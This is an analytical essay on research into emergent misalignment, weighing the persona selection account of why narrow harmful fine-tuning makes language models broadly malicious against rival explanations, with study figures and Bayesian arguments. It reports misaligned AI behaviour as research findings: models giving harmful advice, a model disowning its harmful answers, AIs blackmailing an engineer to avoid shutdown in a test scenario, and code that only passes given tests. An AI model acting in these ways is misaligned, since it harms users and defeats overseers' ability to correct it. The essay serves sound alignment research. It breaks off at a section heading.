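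The mathematics supports this reading up to a point. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule gives:

log P(persona | examples) = log P(answers | persona, questions) + log P(persona) + a constant

The usual training error is the first term on the right with its sign reversed. If training also favours small changes, the penalty for larger ones acts like the second term with its sign reversed, so a solution that requires a large change corresponds to an improbable persona. A generally malicious doctor and one who is malicious only about medicine would give the same bad medical advice, so the first term is the same for both and only the second can separate them. If the generally malicious doctor is a hundred times as probable at the start, no number of medical examples will change that ratio.

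Both accounts therefore fit the original result, and the persona account adds a reason why the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. There could be other reasons. For example, a network might have a general mechanism for producing harmful text, whoever is speaking, and training might strengthen it because that is easier. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by changing the pre-training text so that people who give bad medical advice are kind in every other way. If characters determine which solution is easier, the narrow one should then become easier. The toy models of Joshi and colleagues were consistent with this argument, since they extended truthfulness to new operations only if some authors were reliable on all of them. Soligo and colleagues suggest that pre-training explains why the general solution is easier, but they did no pre-training experiments.

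A less direct test is whether the side effects of training resemble the way traits go together in people. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained or prompted three models to show each of 24 traits, such as spitefulness, cooperation or a desire for power, and measured how the other traits changed. They then had Claude forecast the side effects from what psychologists know about human personality. These forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the side effects of fine-tuning, rising to 0.41 for the traits most closely linked in people. Forecasts based on the side effects in other models had a correlation of 0.71. Human psychology therefore explains some of the pattern, but much less than we would expect if the model were just choosing among human characters. Some side effects were also in the wrong direction, with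 models trained to be cooperative becoming less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

Bayes' rule also implies that learning a character has either of two traits multiplies the probability of the other by the same factor. Suppose that of 100 characters, 20 are rude, 10 are dishonest and 8 are both. Learning that a character is rude raises the probability of dishonesty from 10% to 40%, and learning that a character is dishonest raises the probability of rudeness from 20% to 80%, a factor of four in both cases. So if fine-tuning only selects characters, training on one trait should affect a second trait about as much as training on the second affects the first. Hunter and colleagues found hardly any such symmetry for fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.18) and more for reinforcement learning (0.56). They used a different scale from this example, so the comparison is rough.

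They also found that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had rather different side effects when used to target the same trait in the same model, with a correlation of only 0.42. They think this challenges the strong form of the persona selection model, since the same trait should suggest the same character however the model learned it. A supporter could reply that the two methods train on different answers, which are different evidence about the character. The efficiency account easily fits the difference, because what is efficient may depend on the training method, but it would have fit matching side effects just as easily.

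### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, accept that models simulate characters. In the persona selection model, harmful training gives the Assistant a darker character and can leave the model's other characters unchanged. Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, which they call collapse. They think collapse can happen alongside selection.

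The experiment used three versions of each of four models: the original, one trained on insecure code, and one trained on secure code. Each version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. As each character, it answered 30 questions about morality ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Change from the original model | After insecure code | After secure code |
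|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale (19% originally) | 73% | 48% |
| Average shift in the spread of answers, as KL divergence in bits | 2.03 | 0.57 |
| Average consistency of repeated answers | −75% | −60% |
| Effective dimensions in the last layer of one Qwen model | −10.5% | about −3.5% |

The last row comes from the models' internal activity while playing 1,000 characters. Costa and Vicente measured how much the activity varied along each independent direction and combined these variances, v₁, v₂ and so on:

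effective dimensions = (v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

The number is 4 when four directions have equal variance and 1 when one direction has all the variance. Moving every character equally far towards villainy would leave it unchanged, so the fall must reflect some other change. But the fall is concentrated in the final layers. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between training on insecure and secure code was only half a percentage point, and the team trained this model once on each dataset.

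The secure-code column shows that most of the loss of consistency also occurs after harmless training, so that loss can't be what makes a model malicious. The remaining difference seems real. After secure code, inconsistent answers usually varied by one point, while after insecure code they often varied by two or more. GPT-4o's answers to the same question, in the same role, differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code and in 2 cases after secure code.

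Costa and Vicente also ruled out some simpler explanations. None of the four models did detectably worse on a test of general knowledge. All three versions of GPT-4o got all 300 answers right when they had to look up numbers in a table and reply in the questionnaire's format. The tendency towards extreme answers also appeared on a personality questionnaire, where such answers made up 60% of GPT-4o's responses after training on insecure code and 27% after training on secure code.

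One of Costa and Vicente's measures doesn't fit easily with the idea of collapse. After training on insecure code, the average answers of different characters moved 70% further apart, although one might expect characters to become more alike if a model can't distinguish them. Costa and Vicente explain that the averages will be further apart if characters answer 0 or 5 instead of 2 or 3. That is correct, but averages that moved closer together would have looked like even better evidence of collapse, so their account has some of the same flexibility as the persona accounts.

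A supporter of the persona accounts might say that the new Assistant is a troll who turns every role into a caricature. Costa and Vicente have partial evidence against this. When they told the original models to play toxic characters, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the insecure-code models, when given no role, rated nearly everything highly. So they didn't answer like those toxic characters, though they might have resembled others that weren't tested.

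Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found another reason to doubt that training gives a model a single, coherent villain persona. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on six datasets and asked each resulting model whether it was more like a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned AI in at least 96% of trials. The models trained on insecure code, legal advice or security advice always chose the aligned AI, yet they often gave harmful answers. For 65% of the test questions, at least one of the insecure-code model's ten answers was harmful. When this model had to identify its own answer from a pair, it was right 97% of the time if its answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was harmful.

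A persona account can explain the insecure-code model as a saboteur who denies being one, and the medical model as a villain who is open about it. As Weckauff and colleagues point out, the persona selection model doesn't imply anything about how coherent the new persona will be, so neither pattern tests it.

Costa and Vicente propose an experiment that would separate selection from collapse. Researchers would train a model on harmful data while penalising any change in the answers it gives when playing other characters. If the Assistant still became malicious, selection would be possible without collapse. If it stayed friendly, damage to the other characters might be part of what makes it malicious when there is no penalty. They haven't run this experiment yet.

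### Explanations that need no persona

The appendix of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes two explanations that don't involve characters. One, from Gouki Minegishi and colleagues, relies on overlapping features. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts can't all be at right angles. If the directions for "security hole" and "cruelty" have a cosine of 0.3, for example, pushing the model one unit along the first also moves it 0.3 units along the second. According to the appendix, Minegishi's team offered the derivation as an intuition and didn't measure the training updates that would show this spillover.

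Minegishi and colleagues think concepts end up close together because they occur together in the pre-training text. The persona account similarly claims that bad traits go together in people, but texts also bring together things that no one person combines. For example, crime stories contain both hackers and the investigators who catch them. If training on malicious code also made a model more like an investigator, that would favour the overlapping-features explanation, because the persona account implies that the model should become less like one.

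Wyse and colleagues offer the other explanation. They think the fine-tuned model follows instructions more readily and also perceives hostile intent in what users write, and they contrast this with a change of persona. But Betley's insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, which are the clearest case of hostile intent. A model that had only become more obedient to hostile users should have complied.

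Li and colleagues found that answers get more harmful the closer a question is to the training data, and they argue that this pattern counts against a general evil persona. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models before fine-tuning, prompted to be evil. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.75 in the fine-tuned models and −0.08 in the prompted ones. But the correlations in the prompted models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so at least one of them showed the same pattern as the fine-tuned models. The two conditions also differ because an instruction to be evil accompanies every question, whereas fine-tuning gives evidence about how the Assistant behaves in one kind of conversation.

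Their experiment on format is harder for a persona account to explain. They rewrote bad medical advice as short computer functions that return the same advice, and made similar changes to other datasets. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. Yet someone who gives dangerous medical advice seems equally reckless in either format. A supporter of the persona account could say the format obscures who is speaking, but this would be another assumption added after the result.

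Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the cause in individual parameters. They gave each one a score:

score = value of the parameter × rate at which the error changes with it

A negative score means that setting the parameter to zero should increase the model's error in reproducing a set of bad answers, so the parameter helps the model give such answers. The researchers removed a small number of parameters that mattered for bad answers but not for ordinary tasks, then fine-tuned the model on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The models still learned to give the bad advice but became much less misaligned on other subjects. In most cases, removing parameters identified with one kind of advice also reduced the effect of another. Removing random parameters didn't work, and neither did removing the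 ones the model uses to comply with harmful requests.

This is good evidence that different kinds of bad advice spread through shared parameters, but those parameters could encode a character or something else. One way to find out would be to ask a model without those parameters to play a villain. Orgad and colleagues' benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, but not role-play. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a related test on one model, in which restricting where training could make changes also reduced the model's ability to portray a bad author on request.

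### Did the model just forget its safety training?

Fine-tuning often makes a neural network worse at things it learned earlier. A chatbot that lost the effects of its safety training might go back to saying whatever a base model would say, which is sometimes nasty. Giordani defends a version of this idea in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). He compared a Qwen base model, the chat model made from it, and the chat model after training on insecure code. He gave each model an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The base model and the insecure-code model both assigned that answer a much higher probability than the chat model did. In its deeper layers, the insecure-code model's activity had also moved partway back towards the base model's.

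The main objection is the secure-code control. If any further training wore away a model's good behaviour, secure code should do so too. The alignment scores that Costa and Vicente measured, out of 100, show how far it does:

| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
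| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Harmless training had no bad effect on the two OpenAI models. It accounts for about a third of the fall in Qwen3 and 15% of the fall in Qwen3.5, and both of those models became much less coherent. Forgetting may therefore partly explain the effect in some models, but not in the ones where researchers first found it.

Models with little or nothing to forget are even more informative. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but never to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary GPT-4o. This version still had some good behaviour to lose, because OpenAI had trained it as an assistant. A base model has no assistant training to lose, but the one that Evans and his co-authors tested often gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code and rarely did after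 training on secure code.

Giordani thinks that insecure code actively reverses the earlier training, rather than simply causing the model to forget it, and that the same code written for a security class does not have this effect. As evidence, he calculated how each example would change the chat model's parameters and found that the changes from the two datasets pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. However, he subtracted an average from these changes before comparing them, which can make similar changes look opposite. For example, the changes (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. The analysis shows that the model distinguishes the two datasets, but not that one undoes safety training and the other supports it.

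If erosion depends on the intent behind the code, it is close to a persona account, because other characters must become more probable when the helpful Assistant becomes less so. The accounts differ about which characters those are. Erosion should bring back the base model's usual mixture, while selection should favour people who would have written the training examples. Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with their base models question by question and found an average correlation of about 0.3 in how harmless the answers were. That corresponds to about 9% of the variation, so most of the pattern must have another source.

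Other evidence suggests that some erosion happens whatever the training data. Hunter and colleagues found that one of their models drifted towards its base model regardless of which trait they trained. Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment even after training on the highest-rated answers from a chemistry forum, though the lowest-rated answers caused more.

Both processes seem to occur together in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). In four open models, misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. The team searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found many stories about villains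 and domination. Simple forgetting explains why some features weakened, but not why the sarcasm and deception features grew stronger.

### Where the accounts diverge

| Account | What it shares with the persona account | Where the two would part | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Broad malice is the easiest way to fit the data | Whether the cost depends on which traits go together in the people who wrote the text | Toy models support this for truthfulness; no test for malice |
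| Collapse | Models simulate characters | Whether the Assistant can turn malicious while other characters stay intact | Role-play becomes cruder, but the decisive test is still to come |
| Distance from the training data | Models generalise from the training answers | Whether format and distance matter when the implied character is the same | Both matter |
| Overlapping features | Links between traits come from pre-training text | Traits that share a text but not a person | No direct test |
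| Obedience and perceived hostility | The model responds to apparent intent | Whether compliance with harmful requests rises | The insecure-code model still refused most of them |
| Shared parameters | One structure serves many kinds of harm | Whether removing it also removes the ability to play villains | A related test on one model suggests that it does |
| Forgetting | The helpful Assistant becomes weaker | Whether harmless training, or a model with nothing to forget, gives the same result | Harmless training does much less; base models also become misaligned |

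One pre-training experiment could test several of these accounts. Researchers would write stories in which bad medical advice and cruelty often appear together but always come from different characters, pre-train a small model on them, and then fine-tune it on bad medical advice. If the model became cruel, overlapping features would be the better explanation. If it gave bad advice kindly, the persona account would have passed a test it could easily have failed.

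## Which predictions of persona accounts came before the test?

Persona claims appeared over several years, so a result can come after one claim but before another. Most of the experiments that Marks and colleagues discuss were already public when they combined these claims in February 2026. To judge whether a result was predicted in advance, we therefore have to find the earliest claim that implies it.

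### The Waluigi effect and base models

One persona idea from before 2025, the Waluigi effect, did directly concern evil characters. Dearnaley discussed it in an essay in January 2024. On one reading, training a model to play a good assistant makes the opposite character easier to bring out, because the training specifies the good character in such detail that a small change is enough to turn it into a villain.

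If the Waluigi effect explains emergent misalignment, a model that never had assistant training should be much harder to corrupt, and a model with refusal training should turn out worse than one without it. But in May 2025, Betley's team reported that a base model often became misaligned too. OpenAI's version of GPT-4o without refusal training also became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

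Someone could defend the conjecture by pointing out that recent pre-training text contains many conversations with chatbots. A base model may have learned from them what a good assistant is like and what its evil counterpart would be like. The base model gave far fewer misaligned answers when the conversation format didn't present it as an assistant, which fits this idea. But this defense would change the conjecture because of the result, turning it into a claim about text on the web rather than about what assistant training does.

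The result that counts against this version of the Waluigi effect favours the core of the persona accounts. If models learn their characters in pre-training, a base model should be vulnerable to the same corruption, whereas this version of the Waluigi effect implies something different about base models.

### Bird names, Terminators and a pangolin

Betley, Evans and others published the experiment with archaic bird names in December 2025, two months before Marks and colleagues explained it. The same article describes an experiment based on the Terminator films. In the first film, from 1984, a machine travels back in time to kill someone, and in the second a similar machine protects people. The researchers trained a model on the protective machine's goals. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals, which appeared nowhere in the training examples.

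A persona account explains this easily. The training identifies the character as a Terminator, and the year identifies the film. The researchers must have suspected this too, because nobody would try the year 1984 on such a model without thinking that the film's story might influence its answers. The experiment is therefore closer to a prediction than the insecure-code result was, since that result surprised the people who found it. But the Terminator researchers published no forecast, and readers can't tell how many similar ideas they tried that didn't work.

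The bird result also does well by Worrall's standard, because no one needed the model's answers to set a parameter. To derive the result, a supporter has to assume that most people who used those names lived in the nineteenth century, and anyone can check that in a library. However, old bird names and old facts appear in the same books. If a model has overlapping representations of things that occur together, training it on the names could lead it to state the old facts without selecting any character.

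Marks and colleagues also explain some older results on out-of-context learning. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and others trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model had seen no examples of Pangolin's answers, but when told to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that descriptions of the Assistant, like sample answers, give a model evidence about the Assistant's character.

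An earlier claim implies this result. Hubinger's team had compared fine-tuning to a long prompt eight months before Berglund's article appeared, and a long prompt saying that Pangolin speaks German would obviously lead a model to answer in German. But almost any theory on which models learn facts from text and can act on them also allows this result, so it gives little reason to prefer a persona account, even though the claim came first.

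### What inoculation prompting added

The first paper on emergent misalignment already contained the main finding behind inoculation prompting, in the control where the user asked for the insecure code. Betley's team based their February 2025 explanation, which appeals to intent, partly on the result of that control, so that result can't also count as a prediction of the explanation.

In October 2025 two teams, led by Nevan Wichers and Daniel Tan, turned the control into a general method. They added a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and left it out after training. Wichers's team used the method to discourage models from writing code that passes only the given tests. Tan's team trained a model on Spanish answers in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English, still in capitals.

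These results came after the February 2025 explanation, which implies that a request should reduce the spread of other bad behaviour too. Tan's team offered a simpler explanation. A request makes the trained behaviour less surprising to the model, so training is less likely to change how the model behaves in general. This explains both the Spanish example and insecure code without referring to character. Both explanations fit the new results, so the results help little in choosing between them.

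*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, published in July 2026 by the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail Nadaf, examines the same contrast at the start of training. Nadaf calculated how the first update on insecure code would change a model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones, and compared this with the first update on the same code when the user had asked for it. The unrequested code pushed harder towards misalignment on 69% of 75 groups of prompts. Persona accounts imply this direction, but the difference was only about 7% of the push the two datasets shared. After 375 training steps, the difference no longer appeared in the model's answers. Harmless conversations also pushed the model towards misaligned answers, slightly more than insecure code did, so the measure is a poor guide to how bad a dataset is.

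### Looking for the character inside the model

If fine-tuning selects a character the model already represents, the change should show up in the parts of the model that represent such characters. OpenAI researchers published the best-known test of this in June 2025, four months after the first persona explanations of emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million features and picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice. They then strengthened these features one by one to see which made the model misaligned.

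The researchers named the strongest feature "toxic persona". Marks and colleagues point out that it also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. Several other features in the top ten concern sarcasm. The researchers selected the features by their activity and effects before working out what they represented, so the search could easily have found features for programming errors or disobedience instead. This makes the search a fairly good test of persona accounts. But a general mechanism for harmful text would also respond to what villains say, and the researchers chose the name "toxic persona" after the search.

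In August 2026, Vetter and colleagues reversed the order by interpreting features before testing them. They read descriptions of the features that had changed most in their models and chose about 30 per model that concerned things like sarcasm, manipulation or attempts to unlock an "evil" mode. Only about 20% of the chosen features could make an aligned model misaligned. But in the three models where they also tested 50 random features from the same pool, the chosen features reached average misalignment rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, compared with at most 0.2% for the random ones. The descriptions therefore helped predict which features cause misalignment.

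If fine-tuning works like a long prompt, training and prompting should change a model in the same way internally. Runjin Chen and others found in 2025 that traits such as "evil" and "sycophancy" correspond to directions in a model's activity, which they called persona vectors. According to Marks and colleagues, training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation all move a model along these directions. Hubinger's comparison of fine-tuning to prompting was two and a half years old by then, so the result was not known when the comparison was made, though nobody seems to have derived it in advance.

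Nadaf used the same idea to find the relevant directions before any harmful training. Nadaf ran identical answers through a chat model from the Qwen family twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as careful. Since the answers were the same, any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects, including code. To check that they weren't just differences in writing style, Nadaf set a maximum overlap of 0.30 beforehand, and the measured overlap was 0.18.

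Nadaf then blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. However, the model with Nadaf's directions blocked also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, which would by itself have kept it harmless. The reverse experiment is better evidence. When Nadaf strengthened the directions in a model without any harmful training, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned.

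The study also tested two other consequences of persona accounts, and only the first held. If bad examples are evidence about their author, examples on several subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad character than the same number on one subject. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects did produce more misalignment, whereas the main alternative implied that it would produce less. Nadaf also reasoned that, on the strongest version of the account, moving a model along the persona directions should hardly affect its error on pre-training text, which would explain why training moves it so easily in those directions. Instead, the error curved upwards about seven times as sharply as along random directions. This result counts against only the strongest version, which no supporter of persona accounts had committed to in print.

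These results all come from one model that had already been through assistant training, so they don't show whether the directions came from pre-training. Christina Lu's team studied the direction that tracks how much a model is acting as the Assistant and found it in base models too, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the web documents about villains and domination that activate the harmful features. This did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did cause it, even in other models. A supporter of the persona selection model can say that a villain in a story isn't the Assistant, so the story gives no evidence about the Assistant's character, while an answer to a user does. That explanation is reasonable, but it fits poorly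 with another result.

### Do role-playing models believe what they say?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared emergent misalignment with deliberate role-play. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, and scaled its output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have believed that light travels through the ether.

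When playing a character, the model gave that character's identity 98% of the time, but false statements that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05 on the scale. After training that caused emergent misalignment, false statements denying historical atrocities or praising those responsible rose by 0.28. When the researchers challenged the models' false claims, the misaligned model stood by them 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the role-playing models.

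Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is qualitatively different from role-play. This seems to count against a simple persona account, in which both are changes of character. A supporter could reply that the historical models received a prompt naming the character during the test, so the Assistant was still playing Darwin on request, whereas the bad advice had changed the Assistant itself. The supporter could add that a more thorough form of character training in the same study raised false statements by 0.12 and made the model defend them 62% of the time, so the difference may be one of degree. The figures 0.05 and 0.28 are also hard to compare, because one is about old science and the other about atrocities. Still, none of the persona accounts had implied beforehand that the two kinds of training would differ in this way.

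Looking inside models can also mislead because, as Marks and colleagues warn, features left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones. Suppose half of the features that shape the Assistant are new, and researchers can recognise 90% of the old ones but only 10% of the new ones. Then 90% of the features they recognise will be old, and the Assistant will look as if it came almost entirely from pre-training. Experiments that strengthen or block features are less affected by this problem, but they show only that old features can cause misalignment, and new ones might too.

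The table lists the main results up to this point by date, with the earliest claim that implies each one.

| Published | Result | Earlier claim that implies it | What rivals would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model told about Pangolin answers in German | Fine-tuning acts like a long prompt (January 2023) | The same, if models can act on facts they learn |
| May 2025 | Base models become misaligned | Characters come from pre-training (2022) | Little effect, if the cause is lost safety training |
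| June 2025 | A feature for toxic characters controls misalignment | Secret flaws suggest a malicious author (February 2025) | Something similar, if harmful text has a general mechanism |
| Summer 2025 | Prompts and training move a model along the same directions | Fine-tuning acts like a long prompt (January 2023) | No clear expectation |
| October 2025 | Asking for other bad habits in training limits their spread | Requested flaws don't suggest malice (February 2025) | The same, if unsurprising data change a model less |
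| December 2025 | Old bird names bring back the nineteenth century | Fine-tuning acts like a long prompt (January 2023) | The same, if things that occur together overlap |
| July 2026 | Directions for reckless speakers can cause misalignment | Post-training selects a known persona (February 2026) | Something similar, if those directions encode harm in general |

Each result came after the claim beside it, so nobody can have used the result to build that claim. In most of these cases, though, people saw the result before they noticed that the claim implied it, so they did not forecast it.

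### Do good AI role models improve behaviour?

Marks and colleagues did make some forecasts in February 2026, including that adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text would give the Assistant better role models and improve its behaviour. An assistant learns early in post-training that it is an AI, and many of the AIs in fiction are murderous. When researchers had Claude Opus 4 complete a sentence about its secret goal, it wrote that it wanted to make paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that Claude learned this in post-training.

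However, they cite an experiment that had already found this result. *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026) reported that adding more positive text about AI to pre-training made models better aligned, and that the improvement lasted through post-training. Changing only the final 10% of the base model's training gave most of the benefit. Anthropic had also been using the method since Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025.

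Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) described that work in May in *Teaching Claude Why*. The group included Marks and Olah, two of the three people who wrote about the persona selection model. They tested models in a fictional situation where an AI can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Training on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the situation had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the name helps to select the character.

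The fall from 65% to 19% doesn't show how much the role models contributed, because the documents also describe directly how Claude should behave. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on stories alone reduced misalignment, and that adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced it by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. But they compared training on stories alone with no such training. A fairer comparison would use the same number of stories about something else.

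In Bayesian terms, role models change each persona's probability at the start of post-training. If post-training then provides strong evidence for a different persona, the effect should disappear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment that illustrates this, although it studied training on documents in general, not AI role models in particular. In the experiment, a model chose crews for trading ships. Some documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others described dispatchers who maximise profit. After training on these documents, the model learned from 8,192 examples in which both kinds of dispatcher would make the same choice.

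When the two later disagreed, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Bayes' rule, applied literally, implies a shift like this. If each of the 164 examples favoured a profit-seeking character by 1.1 to 1 and the other 8,028 favoured neither character, together they would favour the profit-seeking character by about six million to one.

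Another of their findings fits the persona account less well. In ordinary conversation, the model that now chose profit still endorsed the charter about as often as before. If one character determines behaviour in general, the model's opinions should have changed along with its choices. A supporter could reply that the training had selected a hypocritical character, since the pre-training text contains many, but nobody would have expected that character in advance. Baines and colleagues also found that documents helped only partly with rules that the later examples never demonstrated, raising obedience to them from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another.

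### Stories about people

*The Persona Selection Model* recommends stories about AIs because the Assistant is an AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study from Evans's organisation, Truthful AI, used stories about humans. In some of them, someone insults a helpful person, who then starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training on 6,000 stories, only 100 of which contained such a scene, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. After training only on stories without any sabotage, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

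The researchers also tested which characters influence the Assistant most. They wrote stories in which helpful people start talking about bees whenever someone tells them not to do something, while dismissive people start talking about crows. They swapped the animals in half of the runs. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10%. In otherwise identical stories, it was also more than twice as likely to copy people connected to an elite university as people from other universities.

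The researchers think their results complicate the persona selection model, although it seems natural on a persona account that the Assistant should learn more from characters who resemble it. A story about a person is not direct evidence about the Assistant, and hardly any character in the pre-training text talks about bees when given an order. The training seems to have attached a new habit to an existing kind of character, and the persona selection model describes that less well than it describes choosing between characters.

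These results also make it harder to explain why the web documents about villains had so little effect. If those documents failed because they were about someone other than the Assistant, the stories about insulted helpers should have failed too. The difference may be due to format, since in most of these experiments the model learned the stories as answers to a user's request. Or the villains may have been too unlike the Assistant. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs had no significantly greater influence than stories about people. This weakens the reasoning behind the forecast about AI role models, even if stories about them do help.

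A good theory of how traits spread should also predict how far they spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (November 2026) compared how often fine-tuned models show a trait on the subject of their training with how often they show it on other subjects. It converted both rates to positions on a bell curve and found that, plotted against each other, they often lie close to a straight line across different models and training settings. Researchers can use such a line to forecast how far a trait will spread, but only after fitting it to data. The persona selection model doesn't imply any particular line. If someone derived one from the pre-training text for a trait nobody had tested, that would be a much riskier prediction than any in the table.

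### Does denial teach deception?

The other forecast was more specific and better timed. Companies often give a chatbot hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and may want it to keep them secret. Developers could train it to say that it can't discuss these instructions, or to lie and say that it has none. Marks and colleagues forecast that training a model to tell this lie would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. They similarly worry that a model trained to deny having emotions or moral status might infer that the Assistant believes otherwise and is hiding it, perhaps with some resentment.

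Nobody seems to have published a direct test as of early December 2026. In April, *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) made much the same forecast about models trained to deny being conscious. It supported the forecast by analogy with emergent misalignment but added no new evidence for it.

*Consciousness Cluster*, from March, reports the reverse experiment. GPT-4.1 normally denies having feelings. After researchers trained it to claim that it is conscious, it expressed new preferences absent from its training data. Training a model to describe itself differently can therefore change more than its self-description. But the researchers ran the experiment to see what would happen and stated no forecast. New preferences are also not the same as dishonesty.

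The closest test of dishonesty found little effect. In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) had a Qwen model guess the gender of bloggers from their writing, and it was wrong about 29% of the time. They trained some copies of the model on its wrong answers and others on its right answers, then asked all the copies about subjects that the Chinese government censors. The copies trained on wrong answers were no more evasive than the others and no more likely to repeat the official line.

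Most of these wrong answers were probably honest mistakes from the model's point of view, so a persona account gives little reason to expect that training on them would produce a liar. Africa and Pfau therefore also selected 34 answers that were persuasive but false. For 74% of them, a classifier could read the correct gender from the model's internal activity. Training on these answers made the model repeat the official line more often but had no effect on a separate test of lying under pressure. Telling the model in the training prompt that it was playing a deceiver had no consistent effect. The results give some reason to doubt that false statements alone make a model deceptive. They don't refute the forecast, since a model that denies having a system prompt has that prompt in its context.

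A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could use the same questions to train one copy of a model to deny that it has a system prompt and another to say that it can't share it, then measure how often each lies about other things. If the first copy lied more, the persona selection model would have passed a test stated in advance. The efficiency account could probably explain that result too, because lying in general may be easier to learn than lying about one subject. Supporters of the persona selection model could make the test more informative by also predicting what kinds of lies the first copy would tell. Someone who denies having instructions is most like a discreet employee, who might hide other secrets for an employer but has no obvious reason to invent facts or flatter the user.

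## How much does emergent misalignment raise the probability of a persona account?

To answer this question with Bayes' rule, we need to know how probable each competing theory was before the result, and how probable the result would be if that theory were true. Nobody has measured either probability for emergent misalignment, so the numbers in the calculations below are illustrative.

Suppose there are three candidate explanations. The first is a persona account. The second is a rival that also leads us to expect broad changes, such as the efficiency account. The third is the view that learning is narrow, so a model trained on insecure code merely writes insecure code.

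| Account (illustrative numbers) | Probability before | Likelihood of broad malice | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona account | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Rival that also expects broad change | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Narrow learning | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.26, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability of the persona account rises from 0.30 to 0.46. The whole increase comes from narrow learning, and the persona account becomes no more likely relative to its rival.

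More experiments of the same kind would not change this. Suppose someone then trains the model on bad medical advice, and broad malice has a likelihood of 0.80 under both the persona account and its rival, but still only 0.05 under narrow learning. The probability of the persona account rises to just under 0.50. More datasets like this can never raise it above 0.50, because the rival's probability rises by the same amount each time. But a single result that was three times as probable under the persona account as under the rival would raise it from 0.50 to 0.75.

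By the same numbers, a supporter of the persona account should have lost confidence in it if the model had stayed friendly. That outcome had a probability of 0.60 under the persona account and 0.95 under narrow learning, so the probability of the persona account would have fallen from 0.30 to 0.24.

### What hindsight does to the numbers

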